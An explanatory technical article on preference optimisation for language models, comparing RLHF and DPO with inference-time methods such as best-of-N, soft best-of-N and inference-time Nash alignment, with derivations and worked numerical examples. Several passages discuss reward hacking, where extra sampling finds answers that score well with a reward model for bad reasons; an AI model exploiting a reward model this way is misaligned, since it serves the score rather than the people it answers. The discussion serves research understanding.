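# Inference-time and diffusion-style preference optimisation as alternatives to RLHF

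## How preferences shape a model's answers, in training and at inference

Preference optimisation makes a language model's answers more like the ones people would choose. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), collects people's judgements about which of two answers is better and uses them to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. A newer group of methods leaves the weights unchanged and works when the model is used. Some draw several answers and return the best one, some steer the wording towards what people like as the model writes, and some rewrite the answer once it is finished.

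Retraining a large model takes time and money, and companies that sell access to their models often don't release the weights. An inference-time method that worked as well as retraining would avoid both problems. Whether any such method can replace RLHF or only supplement it depends on how the two approaches work.

### Answers as probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $y$, made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, is the product of the steps:

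$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.5 to the first token of a short answer, 0.4 to the second token after the first, and 0.9 to the marker that ends the answer. The whole answer then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, so about 18 runs in 100 will produce exactly that text. Here we therefore treat a model as a probability distribution over answers, written $\pi$.

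A good answer can be in that distribution without being likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model trained only to predict internet text, with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms and stops. That training includes more than RLHF, so the example can't isolate what preferences contribute, but it shows the kind of change involved. Both models had the fact available, and the further training made a sensible reply built around it more likely.

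A preference method starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has usually learned to follow instructions from human-written examples.

### From comparisons to a reward

People's preferences usually enter as comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that it is often easier to get people to judge which of two answers is better than to get experts to write good ones. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI work that set the pattern for RLHF on language models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

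To turn pairs into a score, researchers assume that each answer has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. The Bradley–Terry model makes this exact:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, the probability that a person picks the first answer is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. A difference of 3 gives 0.95. A reward of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

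A reward model is a network that estimates $r$, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each pair of prompt and answer. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the answer the person chose and $r_r$ the score of the one they rejected. In the example above, this loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first answer and 1.31 if they picked the second. The less likely a choice was under the current scores, the more it changes them.

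The contractors who labelled answers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of these labellers correctly predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had learned from. The 69.6% figure is close to the rate at which people agree among themselves, but it is an average over ordinary pairs of answers. It is little evidence of how well the models score the strange answers that turn up when someone searches hard for a high score.

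### What RLHF and DPO change in the weights

Ouyang and colleagues worked in three steps. They first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations by the labellers (about 13,000 prompts), then trained a reward model on rankings (33,000 prompts), and then ran reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels. In this last step the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the weights so that the tokens of high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity it tries to maximise is

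$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the reference model. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the new model's own answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores stop being reliable.

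Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. These models are old, but the comparison is still useful because it shows that good prompting closed only part of the gap.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best possible solution to the objective above has a known formula, and that one can run the formula backwards, so that a model's probabilities imply a reward. Up to a term that cancels in any comparison, the implied reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry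 loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over a fixed collection of pairs. Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. At the start $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both implied rewards are zero, and the implied chance of the right choice is one half. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The implied chance rises only to about 0.53, so there is still plenty of pressure to go further. Each update raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. Note that only the gap enters the loss. DPO can make progress on a pair while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided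 the rejected one falls faster.

After either procedure, the reward model is no longer needed because the preferences are in the model's weights. Generating each token takes the same amount of compute as before.

### Preference optimisation at inference

Inference means running a trained model. Inference-time preference optimisation is any method that makes answers better match preferences as they are produced, without changing the answering model's weights. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) likewise distinguishes RLHF, which uses the learned reward to fine-tune the model, from inference-time methods, which leave the reference model unchanged and use the reward only when a prompt arrives. The simplest such method is best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score.

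The difference between using preferences in training and at inference can be narrow, as an experiment in *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers used the same reward model for both. For DPO, they sampled five answers to each training prompt, had the reward model pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs. For their own method, TPO, the reward model picked the best and worst answers to the user's actual question, and the language model wrote a critique of the two and used it to revise its answer. The reward model's feedback changed the weights in DPO, whereas in TPO it was added to the prompt.

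Prompting, which means writing better instructions or adding examples, resembles inference-time preference optimisation because it also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but nothing scores the answers. Test-time preference optimisation (TPO) is a borderline case because its critiques go into a prompt. It counts as preference optimisation because a reward model decides which answers to compare and which to keep.

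Lambert defines inference-time scaling as improving performance by using more computation during generation, either through longer chains of reasoning or through several samples. Best-of-N fits both this definition and the description above. Longer reasoning also uses more computation, but it need not be guided by an estimate of what people prefer.

A program can also check answers that have a definite solution. In Lambert's example, the sum of the primes below 20, it compares the reply with 77. No such program exists for "explain the concept of opportunity cost", so someone has to judge clarity and helpfulness. With a perfect checker, extra draws in best-of-N can only help, but with a reward model each one is also another chance to find an answer that scores well for bad reasons. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, and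 others call this problem reward hacking.

Papers often describe inference-time methods as "training-free", but these methods only avoid training the model that answers, and many rely on other models that had to be trained. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the label both to a method that needs only three examples and a system prompt and to methods that guide each token with a reward model or a value function, which estimates the reward an unfinished answer will eventually receive. The survey lists low data needs among the advantages, which is fair for the prompt but much less so for a reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons. Other methods use an aligner model, a second network that has learned to rewrite answers into preferred ones. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes emulated fine-tuning, which uses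 a reference model and its aligned counterpart to steer a third model, and producing that pair requires preference training.

### Denoising, and two meanings of "diffusion-style"

Diffusion models, which produce many of today's AI images, work by removing noise. Training blends a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ grows. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step, so broad shapes appear early and fine detail late. Many text diffusion models use masks instead of noise. They are trained on text with some of the tokens hidden, and they generate text by starting with a row of blanks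 and filling them in over several passes. Unlike an ordinary language model, which fixes its first word before producing the second, a diffusion model has a rough version of the entire output from the start and keeps improving it.

In work on preferences, "diffusion-style" can mean two things. The first is steering a real diffusion model, using a reward to influence the denoising steps so that the final image or text scores higher. The second is the method called DiffPO, which uses no diffusion model. An ordinary language model writes an answer, and an aligner model then rewrites the whole text as if it were a "noisy" version of a better one. Because this resembles denoising only by analogy, mathematical results about real diffusion models do not carry over to DiffPO, and DiffPO's test scores are not evidence that steering image models works.

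### How researchers measure preference

Three benchmarks come up constantly, and in each a language model, called the judge, assesses the answers in place of human raters. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 instructions typical of user requests. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what that percentage would be if the two sets of answers were equally long. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), measures the win rate against a fixed baseline model on 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts filtered from 200,000 real user queries. In MT-Bench, the judge scores each of a model's replies in two-turn conversations out of ten.

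### What replacing RLHF would require

Suppose someone proposes to skip RLHF altogether and get its benefits at inference. For that to work, five claims have to be true.

1. The target is the same. RLHF and DPO aim at a particular distribution over answers, and the inference-time method has to aim at it too, or at one that people like as much.
2. The target can be reached. The method can only work with what the reference model is able to produce. Hanneke and colleagues give a simple bound: if each draw is good with probability $\gamma$, then $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$ draws are enough to include a good one with probability $1-\epsilon$. For 99% confidence that means about 46 draws if one answer in ten is good, and about 46,000 if one in ten thousand is.
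3. The reward model can be trusted, including on the unusual answers that a hard search brings up.
4. Measured quality is equal, on the same prompts and with the same judge. The choice of measure can change the verdict: Sriraman and Block prove that some approaches from earlier theory are suboptimal once the yardstick is win rate.
5. The cost is acceptable. RLHF is a large bill that the developer pays once, while an inference-time method adds to the price of every answer.

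Someone who only wants to run best-of-N on a model already trained with RLHF just needs the answers to improve enough to justify the extra samples.

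## The target distribution that RLHF and inference-time methods share

The first of the five claims is that RLHF and inference-time methods aim at the same distribution over answers. A few lines of algebra show that this can be true for methods that use a reward model.

### Solving the RLHF objective

RLHF maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt $x$, both parts are averages over the model's own answers, so they fit under one average:

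$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Next, take out a factor of $-\beta$ and move the reward inside the logarithm, using $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The bottom of the fraction is almost a probability distribution. It is never negative, but over all answers it adds up to some number $Z(x)$ instead of one. Dividing by $Z(x)$ fixes that:

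$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is largest exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues derive this for any reward function, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an AI agent passes through.

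This $\pi^*$ is the target distribution. To compute it, multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the results add up to one. Here is a prompt with only three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

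At $\beta = 1$ the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to 1.75. Dividing each product by 1.75 gives the fourth column. Answer A is the worst but still the most likely, because the reference model gave it such a high probability. Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers, which makes C the most likely answer instead of the least likely.

The ideal model $\pi^*$ doesn't always answer C. At $\beta = 1$, a model that did would get a reward of 2 minus a KL penalty of $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3$, for a total of about −1. The reference model gets 0.35, and $\pi^*$ gets 0.56. The target approaches "always C" only as $\beta$ approaches zero.

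### Why DPO has the same optimum

Let $w(y) = \pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which the target changes an answer's probability. Solving the formula for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log w(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the last term, being the same for every answer to a prompt, drops out of any comparison. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the target makes C 4.22 times as likely as before and A 0.57 times as likely. The difference between the logarithms of those two numbers is 2, which is the gap between the rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people's choices therefore follow

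$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{w(y_1)}{w(y_2)} \right)$$

The DPO loss contains the same expression, with $w$ computed from the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, instead of $\pi^*$. Given unlimited comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted choice probabilities match the real ones. That fixes the ratio between every pair of answers, and since probabilities sum to one, $\pi_\theta$ must equal $\pi^*$.

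The proof assumes that choices follow Bradley–Terry, that the comparisons cover all the answers, and that the network can represent any distribution. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two optima coincide only under a condition. When that condition fails, a model with a slightly wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers than $\pi^*$ has a lower DPO loss than $\pi^*$. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) traces a similar mismatch to the limited set of distributions that a real network can represent. Under such limits, neither method is always better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one case in which RLHF learns a constant reward and returns the reference model while DPO gets arbitrarily close to the optimum, and another in which DPO, not RLHF, learns nothing.

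### RLHF as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a belief given new evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about what to write, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the belief after the update.

Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example leaves the target unchanged, since only differences between rewards matter. At $\beta = 1$ the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ become 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and we can treat each as the probability that a reader would accept that answer. The target is then the distribution of the reference model's answers given the evidence that the reader accepted.

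That reading gives a way to sample from $\pi^*$ without any training, called rejection sampling. It draws an answer from the reference model, keeps it with its acceptance probability, and otherwise draws again. On any one draw, the probability of drawing and keeping A is 0.095, B 0.092 and C 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, the same as in the table. Getting one accepted answer takes 4.2 draws on average here and about 10 at $\beta = 0.5$.

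Statisticians generally handle a posterior they can't work with directly in one of two ways. Variational inference fits a manageable distribution as closely as possible to the posterior, and sampling methods draw examples from it. Korbak and colleagues show that RLHF is variational inference, where training adjusts the model's weights to fit the posterior, and that methods which alter the generation procedure correspond to sampling. This separates choosing the target from approximating it, and either step can fail independently. They acknowledge that this account does not yet explain why reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF runs, and that it offers little help with practical settings.

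On their account, the KL penalty keeps the optimal model from putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, which it would otherwise do even if the reward perfectly recorded what people want.

### Are training and inference interchangeable?

The argument that inference-time methods are alternatives to RLHF starts from the fact that, for a given reference model, reward and $\beta$, RLHF has exactly one ideal result, $\pi^*$. The formula for $\pi^*$ contains no weights trained by RLHF, so a procedure that samples from it at inference achieves the same ideal result. Users see only the answers, so they can't tell how the system arrived at that distribution.

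Recent theory often starts from this position. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes RLHF and DPO as approximating the solution by fine-tuning, and reward-guided decoding as approximating it during generation. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) likewise treat sampling from $\pi^*$ as the test-time counterpart of preference training. This holds for ideal versions of both procedures, but real ones depart from it in several ways.

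Trained weights only approximate $\pi^*$. There may be no setting of the weights that represents it exactly, as Korbak and colleagues point out, and training stops after a finite number of steps anyway. By the last equation of the derivation, the objective falls short of its maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is small when $\pi$ is close to $\pi^*$. Suppose training in the example ends at probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. The objective is then 0.54 instead of 0.56, although C comes up 15% of the time instead of 21%. Two systems can therefore both score close to the maximum on RLHF's objective and still behave differently. The one closer to $\pi^*$ is not necessarily the better assistant, because $\pi^*$ reflects the reward model's errors.

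Training also carries lessons from one prompt to another. A model that has learned from thousands of prompts to give the answer before the background will do the same on the next prompt without extra compute, while a per-prompt search starts afresh. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, count this sharing as a weakness, because using one set of weights for every prompt sacrifices accuracy on individual prompts for good average performance, whereas a sampler can keep applying compute to the prompt at hand. Reinforcement learning has a further advantage with rare answers, because it samples from the model as it changes. Once training has made a good answer ten times as likely, the next round finds it ten times as often, a benefit unavailable to a search that returns to the reference model for every prompt.

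Then there is the sum $Z(x)$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can add it up. Training gets around the problem because $Z(x)$ drops out of both the RLHF and DPO calculations. A sampler can get around it too, by working with ratios: in the example at $\beta = 1$, C is $e^2 \times 0.05/0.70 \approx 0.53$ times as likely as A under the target, whatever $Z$ is. Faria and Smith build their sampler on this ratio. (Best-of-N, by contrast, matches $\pi^*$ only roughly and under strong assumptions.)

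The difficulty of finding good answers is harder to avoid. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the running time of rejection sampling grows with the largest value of $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This value is 4.2 in the example. For an answer of $H$ tokens it can reach $2^H$, or about $10^{30}$ at 100 tokens, even if the target never more than doubles the probability of any one token. So although RLHF and inference-time methods share a target, 64 draws may be far too few to sample from it.

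### Preferences that no score can represent

So far we have assumed that a reward representing people's preferences exists. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic example to show that it may not. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person's preferences are consistent, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No score can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A.

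Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a reward that agrees with every majority exists if and only if there is no such cycle. By symmetry, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these people's preferences gives A, B and C equal scores, so the RLHF target $\pi^*$ is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the three two-to-one majorities have no effect on the model.

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are, and the evidence is thin. When Liu and colleagues chose the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of cases were cyclic. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, assuming that people's rankings are partly random and that no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest. The measured rates come from judge models, not people. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports cyclic verdicts on long answers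 at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. On summaries, *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. Cycles in a single judge's verdicts may come from its own unreliability rather than the kind of disagreement found among people.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes most cycles to near ties, subjective tasks or annotator groups that disagree. Its data pipeline corrects or down-weights the comparisons responsible when they conflict with a reward model fitted to human-verified labels. This treatment seems right for near ties but wrong for the three groups above, where nobody made a mistake.

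### Nash alignment at inference

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the score with a preference model, which compares two answers and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. Training becomes a game between two models, where each one's payoff is how often its answers beat the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a distribution over answers that no opponent beats more than half the time. For the three groups, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. A model that always answered A would lose two comparisons out of three to one that always answered C. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, with a KL penalty for each player.

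Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is a single answer, rather than a mixture, exactly when some answer beats every other one by a majority. If D beats A, B and C, the equilibrium is D alone, even though A, B and C form a cycle.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) moved the game from training to inference. Both of its algorithms draw $N$ answers from the reference model and run the preference model on every pair, or 2,016 pairs for 64 answers.

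- Best-of-Nash computes the equilibrium among the $N$ candidates by linear programming. It looks for the mixture whose worst result against any single candidate is as good as possible.
- Nash Mirror Descent approaches the equilibrium in rounds. It starts with equal probabilities, computes each candidate's win rate against the current mixture, multiplies the candidate's probability by $e^{\text{win rate}/\beta}$ and rescales. At $\beta = 1$, a candidate that wins 60% of the time gains on one that wins 40% by a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. The full algorithm keeps two linked mixtures and returns an average over the rounds.

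The update in Nash Mirror Descent has the same form as the target distribution, but it pulls the policy towards an earlier mixture instead of the reference model. Neither algorithm aims at $\pi^*$, so they can replace RLHF only if people like their results as much.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that both algorithms come as close to the equilibrium as any inference-time method can, up to a constant factor. The remaining gap depends on the preference model's error, $\varepsilon$, multiplied by a measure of coverage. This measure takes the worst case over all possible distributions, which equals one divided by the probability of the reference model's rarest answer. For the three-answer table it is 20, and with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the theorem requires 424 draws to choose among the three answers. For real text the required number of draws is astronomically large, so the evidence that the algorithms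 work in practice has to come from the experiments.

In the main experiment, the reference model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with instruction training but no preference training. A judge model compared its answers with the datasets' reference answers on 100 prompts per dataset, judging each pair in both orders. The table gives win rates in percent for $N = 64$, counting a draw as half a win. The last column shows results for a simpler control that returns the candidate with the best average result against the others.

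| Dataset | Reference model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 |

The gains over the reference model are large, but the equilibrium seems to contribute little to them. The control does almost as well, and with 100 prompts a gap of one to three points could easily be chance. Hosseini and colleagues looked into why and found that in 73.8% of their samples of 64, the control's choice beat every other candidate head to head, in which case all three methods return the same answer. They also trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model on the same HelpSteer2 data. With 128 draws, best-of-N with the reward model reached 64.0% and Best-of-Nash 68.0%, from a base of 47.0%.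 The four-point gap may reflect cycles, or only that judging two answers side by side is more accurate.

The comparisons with fine-tuned models are encouraging but narrow. On TLDR, both algorithms matched a DPO-trained version of the same Llama model. The researchers reasonably left out the other two datasets because the DPO model had trained on them, which would have made the comparison unfair. As a result, nobody has yet compared the algorithms with DPO where DPO had relevant training data. On HelpSteer2, they also fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the training version of the Nash game. Its win rate rose from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0% with the same preference model. However, the fine-tuned model was trained on a single pass through the data, while the inference-time methods used 64 attempts at every answer.

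On TLDR, shrinking the preference model from 8 billion parameters to 0.4 billion made little difference to the win rates. Changing the model that writes the answers had a larger effect, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma had clearly lower win rates. Hosseini and colleagues accept that when the reference model assigns negligible probability to good answers, neither algorithm can recover them and fine-tuning is still needed.

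## Best-of-N sampling: choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model at inference, and it takes three steps:

1. Draw N answers to the prompt, independently, from the reference model.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Best-of-N sampling needs neither the model's weights nor its token probabilities, so it works on models available only through an API.

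Best-of-N sampling began as a way to compare metrics. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. They used each metric to choose the best of up to 2,048 summaries, then asked people to judge the chosen ones. Quality peaked with fewer candidates under ROUGE, and at a much lower level. Best-of-N suited this test because it uses only the order of the scores, so metrics on different scales can be compared fairly.

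A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used best-of-N sampling to produce the answers themselves. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. The best system drew 64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter model and returned the one that the reward model ranked highest. For a fixed amount of compute, drawing several answers helped but drawing too many did not, so the researchers used a smaller N for smaller models, with 16 draws at 13 billion parameters and 4 at 760 million.

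Nakano and colleagues called best-of-N sampling "rejection sampling", a name with two other uses. It also refers to the procedure from the previous section, which keeps or discards each draw at random. Lambert uses it for a training pipeline that selects high-scoring answers and then fine-tunes the model on them.

### What N draws achieve

If no two answers get the same score, the best of N draws outscores one fresh draw from the same model with probability N/(N + 1). Each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh draw does so with probability 1/(N + 1).

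The KL divergence takes slightly more work. Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of N falls below $u$ only if all N draws do, which has probability $u^N$, so its density is $N u^{N-1}$. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at position $u$ by $N u^{N-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier:

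$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The table gives both formulas for the three values of N used in WebGPT. The last two columns give the exact figures for the previous section's example, in which the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

| N | Win rate, N/(N + 1) | KL, log N − (N − 1)/N | Win rate in the example | KL in the example |
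|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.739 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 0.907 | 1.58 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 0.969 | 2.78 |

The exact figures are lower because the same answer can be sampled twice, and the two copies tie. Stiennon and colleagues had given the KL formula as exact, and many later papers repeated it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that both formulas are only upper bounds. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true KL in this case never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, however large N gets, and the win rate levels off at 0.75 if a tie counts as half a win.

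The formulas' error depends on the probability of the reference model's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the KL formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$ and the win rate by at most $(N-1)\delta/2$. With 64 draws and no answer likelier than one in a million, the KL error is below 0.01, so the formula is safe for answers of several paragraphs. It fails on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a model gives nearly the same reply each time. Beirami and colleagues found it too high on such prompts at about 20 draws. They propose an estimator that also uses the reference model's probability for the returned answer, and it stayed close to the true KL in their tests. Because the original formula can overstate the KL, published charts that plot quality against it have, if anything, made best-of-N look worse than it is.

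The calculated win rate of 98.5% overstates how often people prefer the selected answer, because the same reward model both picks the answer and judges it. When Nakano and colleagues asked people to compare the best of 64 answers with a single draw, people preferred the selected answer 68% of the time. Some of that gap comes from errors in the reward model. The rest would remain even with a perfect reward model, because people disagree about answers of similar quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 68% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.75.

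### Soft best-of-N and the target distribution

Best-of-N and RLHF both favour high-scoring answers, but they don't favour them in the same proportions. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a variant that comes closer to RLHF's target. It draws and scores N answers as before, then picks one at random, choosing answer $y_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}}$$

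When β is very large, all the exponentials are close to 1 and the choice is random, which gives back the reference model. As β approaches zero, the highest score dominates the sum and the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. With β fixed and N growing, the output approaches the target distribution π*. Here are the three-answer example's probabilities, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

| Answer | Reference model | Target at β = 1 | Best-of-4 | Soft best-of-4 at β = 1 |
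|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

No value of β makes the target match the best-of-4 column, because the target never gives B more than 0.40. The two differ because best-of-N does not depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. If C's reward rose from 2 to 200, the target would return C almost every time, but the best-of-4 column would not change.

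The match is exact when the reward is $\log u$ instead of the original score, where $u$ is the answer's position in the ranking, and β is 1/(N − 1). The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then $u^{N-1}$, which is the best-of-N multiplier up to a constant. Best-of-N therefore solves RLHF's objective for this rank-based reward, provided there are no ties. Whether that counts as the same target depends on whether the size of a reward gap matters. Under Bradley–Terry it does, because a wider gap predicts a stronger preference.

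How much this matters depends on what one measures. In a three-answer example from Beirami and colleagues, best-of-N and the target gave visibly different distributions but almost the same win rate at equal KL. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* has an example in which best-of-N earns clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL until N reaches about 50. I think these results are compatible because win rate depends only on how answers rank, not on how far apart their rewards are. The rewards in the second example are far apart, with one answer scoring 0.82 and the others 0.16 and 0.02.

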